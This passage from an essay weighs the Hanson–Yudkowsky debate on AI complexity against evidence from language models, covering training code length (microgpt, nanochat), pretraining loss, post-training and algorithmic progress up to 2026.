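Sublime also objects that training needs an objective function, a formula for how good an output is, and that this formula must be differentiable. This means it must have a well-defined slope, which the training program uses to adjust the weights. Many useful scores, such as whether a proof is valid, have no such slope.

Reinforcement learning gets around this problem. Suppose a network gives each possible answer y a probability p(y), and a checker gives it a reward R(y), such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The expected reward J and its slope with respect to the weights are

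J = Σ p(y) R(y)

∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y)

Only the network's probabilities need a slope. The reward is an ordinary number, so the checker that produces it can be a chess rulebook, a set of software tests or a program that verifies proofs. The training program can estimate the sum by sampling answers from the network. The use of such checkers also weakens Sublime's claim that networks trained this way can't work with hard rules, although the rules often remain in a separate program.

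Sublime's argument against a sudden growth of intelligence uses a function L, which measures how far a network's abilities extend beyond its training examples. L is positive if the network generalises, zero if it can handle only the examples it has seen, and negative if it fails even on those. Sublime assumes that L never decreases as the number of training examples grows, and that it approaches zero as this number becomes very large. If so, repeated rounds of training would bring smaller and smaller gains.

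These assumptions contradict the argument they are meant to support. If L never decreases and approaches zero, it can't have been above zero earlier, so no network could ever generalise. Even if L first rose and then fell, the limit would apply only to a fixed design, and developers regularly train new designs, although this is expensive.

Sublime also took the need for three separate kinds of program as proof that none was general. This fairly described much of AI in 2023, but a single language model can now do work that once required several of these systems. The objection that chatbots often made simple mistakes was also accurate, but it applied to the models of that time and could not prove a permanent limit.

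### What each side would accept as evidence

Hanson thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. The human brain is one such system, and he expected artificial ones to provide more evidence once they existed. Until then, he suggested looking at the strongest and broadest systems available. We could learn little from one capable program that relies on a single simple tool.

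A commenter on Hanson's reply said that two kinds of evidence would favour Yudkowsky's view. One was a scientific consensus, which does not exist, that the human brain is simple and uniform. The other was long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. The commenter noted that AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a trend but was only one data point.

According to another comment, the trend would require researchers to keep finding ideas that replace whole groups of hand-designed parts, first within one task and then across many. Otherwise, neural networks would develop like most software, in which more features require more parts. AlphaStar seemed to fit the second pattern, because it played a more complicated game than Go and its training was also more complicated. According to Sublime, the space of possible games was too large for pure self-play, so AlphaStar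 began with 65,000 human games. It also trained against "exploiters", programs designed to find its weaknesses.

Yudkowsky anticipated a different defence of Hanson's position, that Go is a closed system while the real world contains many facts that people took centuries to discover. On this view, an AI might be unable to acquire those facts quickly, however good its algorithm. Yudkowsky found this implausible because people learn such facts from one another, and he wanted the assumption written down so that others could watch for evidence against it.

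Another commenter concluded from the same difference between Go and the world that a general AI, unlike AlphaGo Zero, would have to learn most of what it knows from people. For example, you can't work out facts about a country you have never visited if you ignore everything people have said or written about it. Language models have since provided evidence about both predictions.

### The general models of December 2026

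The strongest language models are now broad enough to be the kind of evidence Hanson asked for. For example, GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on research-level maths problems. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

These models also do much of the programming and a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used ratings from its own models for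 this estimate, so the exact share is uncertain.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data for a separate assessment. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

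Public models show the same general trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

In 2017, Hanson wrote that AI might need centuries to reach human level across the whole economy if progress continued at past rates. Progress has since been faster than those rates. But his claim about complexity could still be right, since complex systems can also develop quickly. We have to look at how people build these models to judge that claim.

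### A language model in 200 lines

*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, presents a program that trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python, without additional libraries. At the 50 characters per line that Lillicrap and Kording's estimate implies, the program is about 10 kilobytes of text.

The program trains on a list of names and then invents new ones. It converts each letter to a number, and a network similar to GPT-2 learns to predict the next letter from the ones before it. To invent a name, the program repeatedly picks the next letter according to the network's probabilities.

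The network's 4,192 weights would take up about 17 kilobytes at 32 bits each, less than half the size of MonoRace's control network. Random guessing among 26 letters and an end-of-name marker would need log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits per symbol. After about a minute of training on a laptop, the network needs about 3.4.

Karpathy says the file contains the full algorithm and that "Everything else is just efficiency." *microgpt demystifying llms* similarly explains that ChatGPT uses the same basic training loop as this program, but divides text into about 100,000 kinds of token instead of single characters, has hundreds of billions of weights, and runs on graphics processors that handle many numbers at once.

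But efficiency matters here. Suppose a large model needs 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for its training, and ordinary Python code does ten million a second. Training would take 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. The 200 lines describe how a large language model learns, much as a page of code describes perfect Go, but both leave out what makes the computation possible in practice.

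*nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a longer, more useful program by Karpathy, which covers everything from preparing text to chatting with the trained model in a web browser. It has about 8,000 lines, or roughly 400 kilobytes at the same 50 characters per line, and also relies on PyTorch, a large software library for neural networks. Four hours of training on a rented computer with eight graphics processors costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a simple conversation. Twelve hours produces one slightly better than GPT-2.

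Nanochat is eight times as long as the limit in Nielsen's prediction, and its models are far from human level. Microgpt is well within the limit but can only invent names. Neither program refutes his prediction, but they suggest that a general model doesn't need a much longer basic algorithm than a toy model, since a much stronger model can use almost the same loop.

### What the short code leaves out

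The largest omission is the training data. GPT-2 learned from web pages, and later models learn from far larger collections of text and code. This material contains accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did without. People had discovered the facts, written the explanations and corrected many of the mistakes before training began.

Training data also has to be selected. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, explain that the public version of GPT-2's training collection had about 9 billion tokens, taken from pages that Reddit users had linked to and given enough votes. Newer collections start from scans of the whole web, and their creators remove poor material with more elaborate methods, such as a separate network that predicts which text will help a model most. A short program can train a model on the resulting data, but the program's length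 doesn't reflect the work of selecting that data.

Training on text is called pretraining, and its usual measure is the average number of bits, or an equivalent unit, that the model needs for each new token:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of a text that was not in the training data, and P is the probability the model gives to each token given those before it. The loss is the data part of a two-part description length, averaged over the tokens. It leaves out the model part, so a lower loss means better compression of the text but doesn't imply a simpler model.

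In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) uses this measure, also called log-perplexity, to argue that progress in AI has a simple core. He accepts that modern AI involves many techniques, but thinks most of them only make use of the intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a network to compress a very large amount of data.

OpenAI's figures show a link between compression and ability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The last model needs about 23% fewer bits than GPT-3.5 to encode the same text. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the results may differ for other kinds of text.

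Compression doesn't account for everything a finished model can do. After pretraining, the model goes through post-training, where it learns from examples of good answers and from rewards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that this reinforcement learning teaches models to solve scientific problems, write code and be helpful, and that the pretraining loss doesn't reflect it.

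Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of his figures. AECI is Anthropic's internal index of results on different tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | better than o3 | 137 |
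| o3 | worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

The three Claude models compress text about equally well but differ by 10 points, and OpenAI's o3 beats GPT-4.5 by 12 points even though o3 has a worse loss. The tests used different settings for different models, so small differences may not mean much. Still, these results would be hard to explain if pretraining alone determined ability.

Post-training can change the weights very little, as in the 26-byte update to a maths model. But someone has to collect the problems and write programs to check the answers, and the 26 bytes include neither. The finished model may also use tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a proof checker, which are separate programs and often much longer than the code that trains the network.

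This looks more like Hanson's complex combination than the 200 lines do. But unlike the parts he had in mind, most of these are not specific to one field. The same graphics processors, software libraries and training loop are used for both biology and law. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, noticed this early. He pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a simple, standard transformer and a lot of computing power, and beat many specialised programs without further training on those programs' tasks. GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2, mainly because it was larger.

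### Algorithms, data and computing power

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. If better algorithms caused most of the later progress, that might seem to settle the argument in Yudkowsky's favour.

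But "algorithmic progress" can mean one deep idea or hundreds of small improvements. Kaplan's figures show that Anthropic gets more from each operation than outsiders believed, but they don't show how many ideas this took. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which ideas work, so even a short algorithm may take an enormous amount of computation to discover.

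Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, similarly thinks progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't become much larger, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Such a speedup would fit Yudkowsky's expectation of AI improving AI, but the resulting designs could be either simple or complex.

Patel and Han provide more direct evidence about the number and kind of improvements. They took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with different combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ operations per model, newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced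 the computation by a factor of about 44.

Researchers had made many design changes, improving how networks represent word order, how numbers are scaled between layers, the starting weights, the rule for adjusting those weights, and the functions that individual units apply. With so many changes, the design resembles the Arimaa program more than AlphaGo Zero. But all these changes are general, in that none of them encodes facts about medicine or rules of grammar.

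The experiment probably understates the value of the new designs. Patel and Han point out that the main benefit of these designs is to make large training runs possible. When engineers scale up an old design, the weight adjustments can grow uncontrollably or vanish, and the processors can run out of memory. A design that saves little computation in a small model may therefore be essential in a large one. A run of 10²⁶ operations is ten million times larger than theirs, so the relative importance of data and design could be very different at that scale. Careful data selection may matter less, because large models have enough capacity to learn from poorer text too.

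*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports that METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, and that measures of capability have not accelerated as much. A new algorithm, better data or more computation could each produce such a change, and the published losses don't distinguish between them.

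### How the answer depends on what is described

Sublime gives enough figures for LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023, to compare different descriptions of one kind of system. LLaMA has 65 billion weights and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The sizes below assume 50 characters per line of code, 16 bits per weight and four characters per token:

| What is described | Example | Approximate size |
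|---|---|---|
| Basic training program | microgpt | 10 kilobytes |
| Complete training program for a small chatbot, without libraries | nanochat | 400 kilobytes |
| Weights | LLaMA | 130 gigabytes |
| Training text | LLaMA | 5.6 terabytes |

Yudkowsky's position is strongest on the training program. The basic loop is short and has stayed much the same since GPT-2, while models have gone from writing uneven paragraphs to doing research. If we count only the loop, this meets the commenter's test of growing capability without added complexity. The companies' full training software has probably grown a great deal, but they don't publish its length.

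Language models also contradict the defence that Yudkowsky anticipated for Hanson's side. People needed centuries to collect the knowledge in books and on websites, but a general algorithm can learn much of it in one training run, without engineers building a separate component for each subject.

AlphaGo Zero's weights had a short description because it used no outside data, but language models are trained on a huge amount of text. Even perfectly compressed, at 1 bit per letter, LLaMA's training text would take up about 700 gigabytes. A short training program therefore gives no useful limit on the complexity of LLaMA's weights.

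Hanson and the commenter who stressed human testimony were closer to the truth here. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, general models started from what people had learned. They may rely on it less as they learn more from rewards and from data they generate themselves. Nobody has yet shown that a model could reach the same breadth without human text.

The weights are almost certainly less complex than their file size suggests. Qiu and colleagues needed close to one bit per weight to describe models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. LLaMA's ratio is similar, so if their result holds at LLaMA's size, its weights would take about 8 gigabytes, which is still more than ten times the size of the human genome. But this is only an upper limit, and it describes a particular model that stores many facts, including ones that a general learner could look up when needed.

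Minsky's theory may also describe a network's trained weights better than it describes the program that trains them. A network that can translate, prove theorems and write software could contain many mechanisms even though one learning rule produced them all. Researchers have already found separate components in chess networks, such as one that looks ahead and another that favors safe moves and sometimes overrides the first. If trained networks do work this way, Minsky would be right that the finished mind contains many mechanisms, and Nielsen would be right that a common principle can produce them.

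Whether Nielsen's thousand-line prediction holds depends on whether the data counts as part of the program. If it does, every existing general model is far over the limit. If it doesn't, the prediction looks much less likely to hold than when he made it, because the essential algorithm already fits into 200 lines. A fast version would be longer, and current models may still lack abilities that need new ideas, but those ideas would have to add more than 800 lines to the basic program to exceed his limit.
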